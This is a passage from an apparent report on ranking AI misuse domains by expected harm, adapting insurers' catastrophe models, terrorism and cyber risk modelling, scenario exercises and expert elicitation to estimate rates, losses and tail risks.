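
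The objection is especially serious for misuse, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person has little in common with invoice fraud. Pooling makes more sense among domains whose losses arise in similar ways, such as different kinds of attack on companies. It also requires accurate standard errors. A heavy-tailed domain that has had no disaster will have a low average and a small calculated standard error, so the formula will give the low average too much weight. The standard error should instead be estimated from the fitted tail or from a range of scenarios.

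### Reporting the chance of each rank

Even after pooling, a single ranking doesn't show how close the scores are. *csranks* (2024) describes software for estimating the uncertainty in ranks. In its example, an international table of school mathematics scores, the 95% confidence set for the United Kingdom's true rank runs from 7th to 23rd.

*Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) starts with an interval for each item and keeps every order that the intervals allow. If two items' intervals do not overlap, their order is settled. In the pooled example, the 95% intervals of all four domains overlap, so all 24 orders remain possible, a cautious result that gives a decision-maker little help.

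Rank probabilities are more informative. To estimate them, the evaluator draws one plausible value for each of the four domains, ranks the values, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each domain takes each place. Within each round, all domains should use the same value for any shared assumption, such as the dollar value of a life. The table shows the results for the pooled example, rounded to the nearest percent and assuming independent, bell-shaped uncertainty. A real analysis of heavy-tailed harm would need skewed distributions.

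| Domain | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 43% | 14% | 7% |
| B | 62% | 37% | 1% | <1% |
| C | <1% | 13% | 58% | 29% |
| D | 1% | 7% | 27% | 65% |

B is almost certainly in the top two, and A has an 80% chance of being there. A developer with money for two safeguards can fund one for A and one for B without deciding which domain is worse. If it can afford only one and chooses B, there is a 37% chance that A is the larger threat.

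These percentages depend on every assumption behind the pooled estimates. If τ is 40 instead of 20, A's chance of ranking first rises from 37% to about 57%, so the evaluator should publish the table for both values.

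## How catastrophe models are built, and how they were adapted to terrorism and cyberattack

When the loss record is too short to give a reliable average, insurers simulate losses with catastrophe models. They list events that could happen, estimate how often each would occur and how much loss it would cause, and calculate the expected loss from the list. Insurers first built these models for storms and earthquakes, then adapted them to terrorism and cyberattack, where attackers choose their targets and respond to defences.

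### Why insurers stopped relying on loss records

When Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida in August 1992, no major hurricane had made landfall in the state for 17 years. Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers $4 billion in 1989, and Insurance & Technology reports that many people had come to see $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost insurers. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated insured losses of up to $13 billion. AIR's Churney and Ma recall that most of the industry did not believe the estimate. Insured losses eventually totalled $15.5 billion, and Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* (2017) reports that the storm bankrupted 11 insurers.

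Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued that the damage should have surprised nobody and that Andrew was far from the worst storm possible. Past losses had misled insurers partly because severe storms are rare, and partly because those losses reflected the buildings that stood at the time. If the number of houses on a coast has quadrupled since a storm last struck, the same storm may cost four times as much. A model avoids this error by simulating storms over today's buildings. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) described a general shift in pricing from long loss histories to models applied to current or expected exposure.

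### The four parts of a model

The hazard part of a hurricane model contains thousands of simulated storms, called the event set, each with a track, a strength and an annual rate. The exposure part lists the location, construction and value of each building. The vulnerability part converts the wind at each building into damage, using curves that engineers derive from tests and past storms. The financial part applies the insurance terms to work out who pays.

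Suppose one simulated storm, with an annual rate of 1 in 100, brings winds of 200 km/h to a wooden house worth $400,000. If the damage curve gives a loss of 30% of the house's value at that wind speed, the loss is $120,000. With a $20,000 deductible, the insurer pays $100,000, so this storm adds $1,000 a year to the expected cost of insuring the house. The model repeats the calculation for every storm and every building. An evaluator who ranks misuse domains can leave out the financial part, because society bears the whole $120,000 loss however it is split between owner and insurer.

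### From an event set to a tail value at risk

Five invented cyberattacks on one country are enough to show how the outputs follow from the event set. Losses are in billions of dollars.

| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Annual chance of an event at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at a hospital chain | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 24% | 4 years |
| Data theft through shared software | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 7.3% | 14 years |
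| Failure of a payment network | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 2.6% | 39 years |
| Self-spreading malware | 0.005 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 167 years |
| Long regional blackout | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The expected annual loss is $1.85 billion, the sum of the fourth column. Malware and the blackout together contribute 54% of it, yet a 25-year record has an 86% chance of containing neither.

To find the chance of an event of at least a given size, modelers add the rates of all events at least that large. For $20 billion, the rates are 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001, which sum to 0.026. If events occur independently, the annual chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.026), or about 2.6%. Plotting these chances against the losses gives the exceedance curve. With only five events, the curve falls in steps. It drops past 0.5% at $100 billion, so that is the 1-in-200-year loss.

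The tail value at risk for the worst 1% of years averages the losses in those years. The blackout occurs in 0.1% of all years. Malware is the largest event in another 0.5%, and the payment failure fills the remaining 0.4%. The average is

(0.1 × 500 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) / 1 = $108 billion

This version counts only the largest event of each year. Counting every event raises the figure to about $110 billion, and the difference is larger when events are frequent or clustered. If the blackout were three times as likely, the expected annual loss would rise to $2.85 billion and the tail value at risk to about $204 billion, but the 1-in-200-year loss would still be $100 billion.

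### Attackers who choose their targets

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers more than $40 billion, modellers applied the same structure to terrorism. The modelling firm RMS launched its version in September 2002. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that it used game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other, and drew on the judgement of senior US officials and outside specialists. According to RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, by 2013 the model simulated more than 90,000 attacks, combining 35 attack types with 9,800 targets. Five urban areas accounted for more than 75% of the expected annual loss in the United States, and New York alone accounted for 41%.

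Terrorism models rely on experts for the attack rates, whereas hurricane models take event rates from weather records. Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014) describes how RMS revised its rates after consulting a panel and reviewing ten years of arrests and foiled plots. RMS lowered the number of large attacks it assumed terrorists plan in the United States each year from four to three. The modelled rate of successful attacks fell from 0.61 to 0.49 a year, and the average annual loss fell by 19%. RMS did not change its damage estimates, so the percentage fall in average annual loss was the same for every insurer.

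Plots fell by a quarter but successful attacks fell by only about a fifth, probably because the model accounts for the government's response. After a successful attack, the authorities suppress some of the remaining plots, so cutting the number of plots reduces attacks by a smaller proportion. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, argued that large attacks therefore do not follow a Poisson process, in which each event leaves the chance of the next unchanged. At 0.61 attacks a year, a Poisson process would produce three or more attacks in a year about once in 41 years. Woo considered three separate attacks in one year far less likely than that, whereas four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004.

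Attackers also switch to other targets when defenders protect one, which Woo calls target substitution. The United States spent several hundred million dollars strengthening its embassies after the 1998 bombings in Kenya and Tanzania. In November 2003, terrorists scouted the well-protected US embassy in Turkey but bombed the British consulate and a bank in Istanbul instead.

Suppose terrorists attack embassies 0.06 times a year and hotels 0.04 times a year, and kill 50 people each time. If guards make embassies impossible to attack, a model with fixed attack rates shows expected deaths falling from five a year to two. But if every attacker switches to hotels, expected deaths stay at five. An AI developer that blocks a dangerous request faces the same problem when the user can turn to another company's AI model.

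In RMS's model, the chance that police foil a plot rises with the number of people involved, because each of them may talk or attract attention. If each member has a 15% chance of giving the plot away, a group of two escapes detection 72% of the time and a group of ten only 20%. This makes the largest plots rarer. AI could make the tail heavier by letting two people do the work of ten, which would remove most of the risk of exposure.

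RMS calls terrorism a "control process" and concludes that the rate of attacks on the United States is quite narrowly bounded. It cites 30 major plots that led to convictions in the decade after 2001, and notes that only three major plotters escaped detection before the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The bound depends on effective policing, and RMS does not think terrorism risk can be modelled in countries without it, except at a few heavily guarded sites. Even in the United States, the model's measure of uncertainty was almost six times the average annual loss. An evaluator has much less reason to assume a narrow bound for misuse of open-weight models, which people can run without being monitored.

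Once the weapon and target are fixed, estimating the damage is a technical problem, much as it is for natural hazards. In August 2003 a car bomb exploded about 25 metres from the entrance of the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta. Blast models suggested that the damage would have cost about one and a half times as much if the bomb had exploded at the entrance.

### Using an insurance model to divide a security budget

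In 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security divided $675 million among 50 urban areas. In 2005 RAND, an American research organization, used the RMS model to estimate each area's share of the national risk. This version of the model covered 37 kinds of attack, from car bombs to the release of smallpox, and calculated expected deaths under standard, enhanced and reduced expert outlooks for the threat. RAND then combined the three sets of results by choosing the shares that minimized the sum of squared underestimates across all cities and outlooks.

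A much simpler indicator, population multiplied by population density, roughly matched these shares, while population alone did little better than chance. RAND accepted the density-weighted indicator for long-term budgets, but that indicator cannot show how a new safeguard or new intelligence would change a city's risk. With an event-based model, an analyst can estimate that change by altering one rate or one loss and recalculating.

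That flexibility requires many assumptions. The 37 attack types did not include suicide bombers or liquefied natural gas tankers. RAND counted only direct consequences, although it thought that wider economic losses might make up most of the risk. RMS itself told the House Financial Services Committee that terrorism changes too much for insurers to rely mainly on probabilities, as they do for natural catastrophes. It recommended that they also track their exposure and model individual scenarios.

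### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts disagree about whether a probability can usefully describe an intelligent attacker. In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its probability of success and by its consequences. They considered the result a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that attacks therefore do not differ fundamentally in this respect from natural hazards or engineering failures.

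Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that an attacker can use the analyst's estimates. Suppose a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood. The attacker expects strong defences against the top two and little chance of success with the bottom two, so always chooses the third, which makes every ranking wrong. Even a random ranking would be right if the attacker instead chose whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed.

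The problem remains even with secrecy, because the attacker may know things that the defender does not. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can reduce B's death toll to 100,000 or reduce both tolls to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, B is the attacker's obvious choice, and the defender should concentrate on reducing B's toll.

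Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker tries A. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The same example gives these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker cannot test B first | Attacker can test B first |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
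| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender can estimate the chance that the attacker is able to test B, the table shows that splitting the defence is better when that chance is above 62.5%. If the defender can't estimate it, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest maximum expected loss, which here is also splitting. The example shows that a model must represent what attackers might learn before they act. It does not show that analysts should abandon probabilities, since it relies on them throughout.

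Recorded success rates can also mislead defenders about which defence is weaker. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks and 11% of type B attacks have succeeded, but elite attackers made most of the A attempts and ordinary attackers made most of the B attempts. The higher rate for A may therefore reflect the attackers' skill rather than a weaker defence.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
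|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

B is easier for both groups. Stronger defences against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double each group's success rate. An evaluator should therefore separate the records by attacker skill before comparing methods of AI-assisted attack.

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also rejected Ezell's appeal to a US military system for forecasting political crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. A naive model based largely on whether a conflict is already under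 way misses every new outbreak, yet an evaluation of the system found that such a model could come close to the 80% target.

Ezell's point about scale still matters for a ranking. A counterexample shows that the formula can fail but not how often, and an evaluator cannot compare fraud with biological weapons without some view of how likely each is. Brown and Cox prefer to ask where spending would most improve resilience, but that question suits a power grid better than a list of dissimilar threats. RAND partly answers their objection by using several threat outlooks. It would answer more of it if the outlooks differed in what attackers know and which targets they prefer, as well as in the total number of attacks.

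### Shared technology in cyber models

A cyberattack can hit firms on different continents because they use the same software, whereas a hurricane damages many houses because they stand close together. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum explain in *AI Catastrophe Risk* how CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, describes each event by its attacker, methods, impact and single point of failure (a technology on which many firms depend, such as a cloud service).

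Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. Their expected annual loss is $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, the yearly total will almost never exceed $300 million. If they all come from the failure of one shared provider, there is a 1% chance each year that the firms lose $10 billion together, and otherwise they lose nothing. The modeller therefore has to know which technologies the firms share.

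AI makes that harder to establish. According to Laux and colleagues, an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date and are often wrong or incomplete, even when companies answer in good faith.

Because of gaps like these, modellers can disagree about the same portfolio. If one modeller assumes that 20% of an insurer's 1,000 clients depend on a provider and would lose $1 million each in an outage, the event costs $200 million. If another assumes 60% and $3 million, it costs $1.8 billion. *Assessing the nature and role of terrorism risk models* examined the three main terrorism modelling platforms that insurers use and concluded that they work in broadly the same way but project significantly different losses. An evaluator who buys an estimate from one vendor should ask which assumptions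 about shared technology affect it most, then vary them.

### CyberCube's event families for AI

In 2026 CyberCube proposed six families of AI events. The table lists each family with one of CyberCube's examples and adds a judgement on whether the family concerns misuse.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The AI's design breaks the law or infringes rights | Authors' lawsuit over pirated books in Anthropic's training data | No |
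| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from the AI | Invented citations in a Deloitte report for the Australian government | No |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a bad decision | An Air Canada chatbot offering a refund that did not exist | Mostly no |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes physical harm, by accident or on malicious instructions | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot | Partly |
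| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI against people or machines, or manipulate an AI system | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million | Yes |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared AI component fails, or someone compromises or withdraws it | The US government forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Partly |

Laux and colleagues designed the families to help insurers find which of their policies might have to pay, so some of the groupings would not work in a misuse ranking. The AI physical perils family, for instance, includes both malfunctioning factory robots and the design of biological agents, because both can injure people and damage property. The adversarial exploitation family includes both scams tailored to one company and AI-enabled worms that could spread to many. In a misuse ranking, the worms would need their own severity curve,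 like other self-spreading attacks.

The classification does not yet include rates, losses or probabilities, so it cannot produce an expected annual loss or an exceedance curve. It is useful as a checklist for spotting missing events. For example, a list built only from attacks on companies would omit the compromise of an AI model that thousands of companies rely on.

### Insurers' retreat from AI risk

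Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. A standard generative AI exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed refusing claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

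The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. According to CSIS, these risks are hard to model and price partly because many companies share the same AI models, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of them at once, and partly because insurers don't know how their clients use AI. Most answers to a Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market were based on opinion, because insurers collect so little data on AI use.

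CSIS also argues that AI losses have no stable average, citing losses from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI confidently generating false content. But the $1.5 billion settlement concerned pirated books, and in the Arup case, which CSIS also cites, criminals used deepfakes to steal money. Part of the spread therefore comes from mixing different kinds of event, which an event set would separate.

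Insurers that do cover AI risks limit their potential losses. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the claims it faces in court.

The exclusions are good evidence that insurers distrust their estimates of AI liability, but much weaker evidence about misuse. Insurers added them largely in response to claims over faulty or infringing products, as lawsuits involving generative AI grew roughly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Laux and colleagues note that cyber and crime policies generally still cover AI-assisted phishing, faster discovery of software flaws and other familiar attacks.

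The availability of terrorism insurance in the US does not prove that modellers trust their estimates of extreme losses, because insurers sell it under a federal scheme that provides up to $100 billion for such losses. In 2013 the head of the insurer ACE said that his company would not offer terrorism cover without the scheme.

### Which practices carry over to AI misuse

Most of the structure carries over, while much of the data and engineering behind natural catastrophe models does not.

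| Practice | Use for AI misuse |
|---|---|
| Event sets | Carry over. Each event needs an attacker, a method, a target, a rate and a loss. |
| Separate frequency and severity | Carries over. The analyst can revise the number of attacks without re-estimating the damage, as RMS did. |
| Tail measures | Carry over. The arithmetic is the same, but the results are only as good as the rates. |
| Stated exposure | Carries over. The evaluator lists who depends on each technology and dates the list. |
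| Independent events at constant rates | Carry over only for small, frequent attacks. Large ones need several sets of rates, with substitution between targets. |
| Long hazard records | Do not carry over. Scenarios and expert judgement have to supply the rates. |
| Engineering-based damage functions | Carry over only for some physical attacks. |

Hurricane modellers can use old weather records because the physics of storms hasn't changed, but old attack records become less useful as attackers' tools change. Exposure can also grow faster with AI, since thousands of companies can adopt the same model within months, while a coast takes decades to fill with houses. This raises the loss from a failure of the model even if the chance of failure stays the same.

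Damage functions work best where physics determines the harm. RMS's simulations of airborne releases account for wind speed, the height of the release and the stability of the atmosphere, and an evaluator could use similar methods for an AI-assisted chemical or anthrax attack. The toll of a contagious disease depends much more on how people respond. The same ransomware may disrupt one company for an afternoon and another for a month, depending on their backups. For manipulation, no engineering test can estimate how much harm a given number of persuasive messages would cause.

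## Scenarios and expert estimates for events that have never happened

For an event that has never happened, an evaluator has no loss data from which to calculate an average or fit a tail. Instead, someone has to imagine the event, estimate the losses it would cause, and judge how likely it is. The US Treasury already organizes part of this work for terrorism, and several groups have tried other parts of it for AI.

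### One invented attack a year

The US government has backed terrorism insurance through a federal program since 2002. Since 2016, the program has included an annual Treasury data call, in which insurers report on their terrorism business and estimate what one hypothetical attack would cost. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a new scenario each year, with enough detail for an insurer to identify which of its clients would be affected.

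Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the 2026 scenario, in which a physical attack destroys several data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider at about the same time. The scenario specifies the location, the kinds of buildings affected and the length of the outage (at most a week). Insurers estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. In another modelled case, attacks on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

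Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. More than 700 companies took part that year, and response rates have been 90% or higher. These figures cover the whole data call, and fewer companies answer the questions about the scenario. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) exempts companies or groups from those questions if they have less than $1 billion in both premiums and surplus.

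The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program* puts insurers' own time at about 51,000 hours a year, which would add roughly $5 million at $100 an hour. The combined cost is small compared with the losses in question.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. One objection is that such a catastrophe might spread worldwide and set off others, while the Treasury's scenarios are local and specific. They reply that the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would resemble damage that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI played a part. Their argument is convincing for a cloud outage, and the Treasury has begun to build the expertise. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*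 (2026) models ransomware at an email provider and the mass revocation of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Their argument is less convincing for a contagious disease, whose toll depends on how people respond, and for political manipulation, where insurers have no comparable experience.

### A loss without a probability

The data call collects estimates of what an attack would cost, but not of how likely it is. A loss of $240 billion adds $240 million to expected annual harm if its annual chance is 1 in 1,000, and $2.4 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. Ranking scenarios therefore requires an estimate of likelihood as well as loss. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to calm exaggerated fears of AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. For that, an AI version of the data call would have to add a question about likelihood.

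The wording of that question matters because a detailed story will almost certainly never happen exactly as written. Suppose a major attack on a cloud provider has a 1% chance each year, 20% of such attacks would physically damage data centres, and 10% of those would happen in Virginia. The full story then has a 0.02% chance each year. An evaluator who multiplies this figure by the loss leaves out nearly all the similar attacks that could happen elsewhere. The loss can come from the detailed story, but the rate should cover the whole class of events that the story represents. People also tend to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of a detailed story, because added detail makes it feel more likely even though it can only lower the probability.

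Insurers' answers also leave out uninsured harm. If insurance covers 40% of the damage and insurers report $100 billion, the total damage is $250 billion. The insured share differs between domains, so a ranking based on reported losses would place well-insured domains too high. Insurers also count deaths only as compensation claims, at far less than the $10 million or more per life that a safety regulator might use.

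### Lloyd's scenarios and near misses

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has studied disaster scenarios for decades. Only 57 firms took part in its exercises in 2023, but the exercises cover climate, terrorism and cyber risks, while the Treasury's data call covers only terrorism. This breadth helps with ranking, because when the same firms estimate several hazards under the same rules, their tendencies to over- or underestimate partly cancel out in the comparison.

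Scenario writers can start with a real event and ask how it could have turned out worse. Woo, who analysed how terrorists switch targets, also developed a method for doing this. The estimate of what the Jakarta hotel bomb would have done at the entrance is a simple example. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm reached computers in about 150 countries before a researcher happened to find a way to stop it. An analyst could ask how much damage the worm would have done if that discovery had come a week later, and how likely that delay was.

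This method can also give a rate for disasters that have never occurred. Suppose a 20-year record contains no $100 billion cyberattack but does contain three near misses, and specialists judge that these had a 10%, 5% and 1% chance of becoming one. The expected number of disasters in those 20 years is 0.16, which is about a 0.8% chance per year.

The estimate depends on finding all the near misses, and companies often keep theirs secret. Defenders also learn from near misses. If a software update has since removed the flaw behind the first case, a forecast should exclude its 10%, and the rate falls to 0.3%. The method works best for events that differ from past ones only by luck or timing, so it will seldom identify an attack that uses a new ability.

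### The "Dark Speculation" model

*Dark Speculation* presents the theory behind the proposal for an AI data call. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. In their method, an agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, which moves that event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate community of underwriters estimates the event's annual rate and loss. The agency adds the product of the two to its running total, publishes the result and starts on another story.

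The model compares this procedure with an analyst who does not speculate systematically. That analyst sees every observed catastrophe but notices an imagined one only with probability π, and so on average misses

missed harm = (1 − π) × annual rate × mean loss

for each imagined catastrophe. If an event would cost $200 billion, has a 1% annual chance and would occur to the analyst a quarter of the time, the expected shortfall is $1.5 billion a year. The shortfall adds up across events, and it is largest at the start, before casual discussion has caught up. The agency should continue until another story is worth less than it costs to write and price.

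Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters who are independent of the writers and can therefore treat a dramatic story sceptically. If a writer imagines a $10 trillion disaster and gives it a 1% annual chance, it adds $100 billion a year to the total expected loss, perhaps enough for a regulator to ban a technology. Underwriters who put the chance at 0.01% reduce that to $1 billion. Rounds of writing should also be independent, because a team that has written five stories about power grids will probably approach the sixth in the same way.

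Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters who estimate frequency guards against a writer's attachment to a story, but the underwriters can still be wrong. In the part of the model that deals with exaggerated fears, their errors about frequency shrink as the imagined disaster grows. It seems more likely that their errors grow, since underwriters have the least experience of the largest events. A very low estimate from them could reflect careful analysis or just that nothing similar has happened in their careers.

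### What the formal result assumes

The model measures the unsystematic analyst's error against the agency's own estimate, which may differ from the true risk. An extension allows the underwriters to misjudge losses, but only with errors that average zero. If they judged every loss to be twice its true size, the agency's estimate could be further from the true risk than that of an analyst who had ignored half the stories.

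The result also assumes a finite mean loss, which the tail indices estimated for epidemics and for some cyber losses rule out. A companion result needs a finite variance, which none of the tail indices estimated for attacks, epidemics or cyber losses allows. The proofs rely on a moment-generating function, which in its standard form does not exist for a power law. Carpenter and colleagues cite other work that handles extreme losses in similar models, but their proofs do not cover the heaviest tails. Capping losses makes the mean finite again, but the mean then depends heavily on the cap, and adding more scenarios does little to settle what the cap should be.

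Adding up stories can also distort a ranking, because each new story can only raise a domain's total, and the domain with the most writers therefore tends to look the most dangerous. If every story adds $1 billion a year, a domain with 20 stories will rank above one with three, even if the second has 50 more that nobody has written. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour risks they already understand, but argue that biased speculation is better than none. Even if that holds for estimates of total risk, it may not hold for the ranking. An evaluator can reduce the problem by dividing each domain into broad classes that cover it completely, including one for "other", and asking for a rate for each class. Extra stories then improve the loss estimate for a class without adding to its rate.

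Publishing the scenarios could also help attackers. But the 2026 data call shows that a scenario can describe the damage in enough detail for a loss estimate while including little about how to carry out the attack.

### Combining experts' probabilities

Experts have to estimate the rates. SaferAI, a research organization, also used expert estimates in its cyber models. The simplest procedure is to ask several specialists separately and average their answers. In a Delphi study, they answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. This exposes misunderstandings, such as one expert giving an annual chance and another a chance per decade. It can also produce agreement without new evidence if experts just move towards the middle.

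Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. The analyst already knows the answers to these questions, and the experts respond with ranges. Suppose two experts each give ten ranges that they expect to contain the true answer 90% of the time. If nine of the first expert's ranges contain it but only four of the second's do, the second expert receives little or no weight. Experts also score higher for narrower ranges, so they can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ones.

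Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who know the limits of their knowledge, which seniority does not guarantee. But the test questions must be about things somebody has already measured, and skill at answering them may not carry over to unprecedented attacks. When events are rare, it also takes a very long time to tell which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, that outcome is only 2.7 times as likely under the second expert's estimates as under the first's.

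The rule for averaging experts' estimates can affect the result as much as the choice of experts. The table combines estimates from two experts who put the annual chance of a $1 trillion event at 0.01% and 1%.

| Rule | Combined annual chance | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.505% | $5.05 billion |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| Mean of the two return periods | 0.02% | $0.2 billion |

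The arithmetic mean adds the two experts' estimates and divides by two, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The results differ about fivefold. If another domain has an event of the same size, and both experts put its chance at 0.3%, that domain ranks second under the arithmetic mean and first under the geometric mean.

Which rule fits depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them has the right theory of the threat and the evaluator can't tell which, the chance is a fifty-fifty mixture of 0.01% and 1%, and the arithmetic mean is correct. If both are making rough guesses from the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. But a single expert who answers zero makes the geometric mean zero. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates. A third expert who says 10% raises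 it to 3.7%, but raises the geometric mean only to 0.46%.

For expected harm, the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates is the safer default because it gives weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. The evaluator should combine estimates by the same rule in every domain and report whether the threat ranking changes under the other rule.

### What 272 experts said about AI risks

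Saeri and colleagues ran the largest exercise of this kind, a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated risks only in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if no new safeguards were added.

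| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe in five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only one of these categories, weapons and cyberattacks, is clearly a kind of misuse. It combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so the study cannot show whether cyberattacks or biological weapons should rank higher. The dangerous capabilities category covers accidents and misaligned AI as well as misuse.

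The intervals overlap too much to establish the order of the top risks. They also measure only how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If every expert on the panel overestimated the danger threefold, the intervals would not reveal it.

These estimates may be somewhat too high. Of 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

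The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. In that scenario, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. This suggests they think the risk can be reduced, but each expert had to imagine the precautions, so the estimates don't show which ones would work.

### What the top band hides

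The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so a $100 billion loss counts the same as a $10 trillion loss. Suppose experts give two domains the same 20% chance of a loss above $100 billion. In the first domain, losses above that point follow a power law with a tail index of 1.4, so their mean is $350 billion and the expected five-year harm is $70 billion. In the second, the index is 1.1, so the mean is $1.1 trillion and the expected harm is $220 billion.

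The difference can be even larger for deaths. Among events that kill more than 1 million people, the mean death toll is about 3.4 million if the tail index is 1.4 and the toll is capped at the world's population. With the index of 0.62 estimated for epidemics, the mean is about 77 million.

The two examples of catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are also far apart in value. Treating them as equal values each death at $100,000, one two-hundredth of the rate implied by OpenAI's legal framework. A financial risk can therefore reach the top level with much less harm than a lethal one. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, an AI-driven increase averaging 4% would add $100 billion over five years. Experts could disagree about whether that is a catastrophe, depending on whether they count accumulated losses or only the losses from a single attack.

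Mean severity is an even poorer guide to expected harm because it treats the levels as equally spaced. An expert who is certain of level 3, which covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, gives a mean of 3. An expert who divides the points equally between negligible and catastrophic also gives a mean of 3, but the expected loss is at least $50 billion, 500 times the top of level 3.

A better survey would ask experts for the probability that losses exceed each of several amounts, such as $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Each expert's answers are points on an exceedance curve, and how quickly the probabilities fall shows how heavy a tail the expert assumes. An expert who says 20% for $100 billion and 2% for $1 trillion is assuming a tail index of 1.

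### Checking whether the answers fit together

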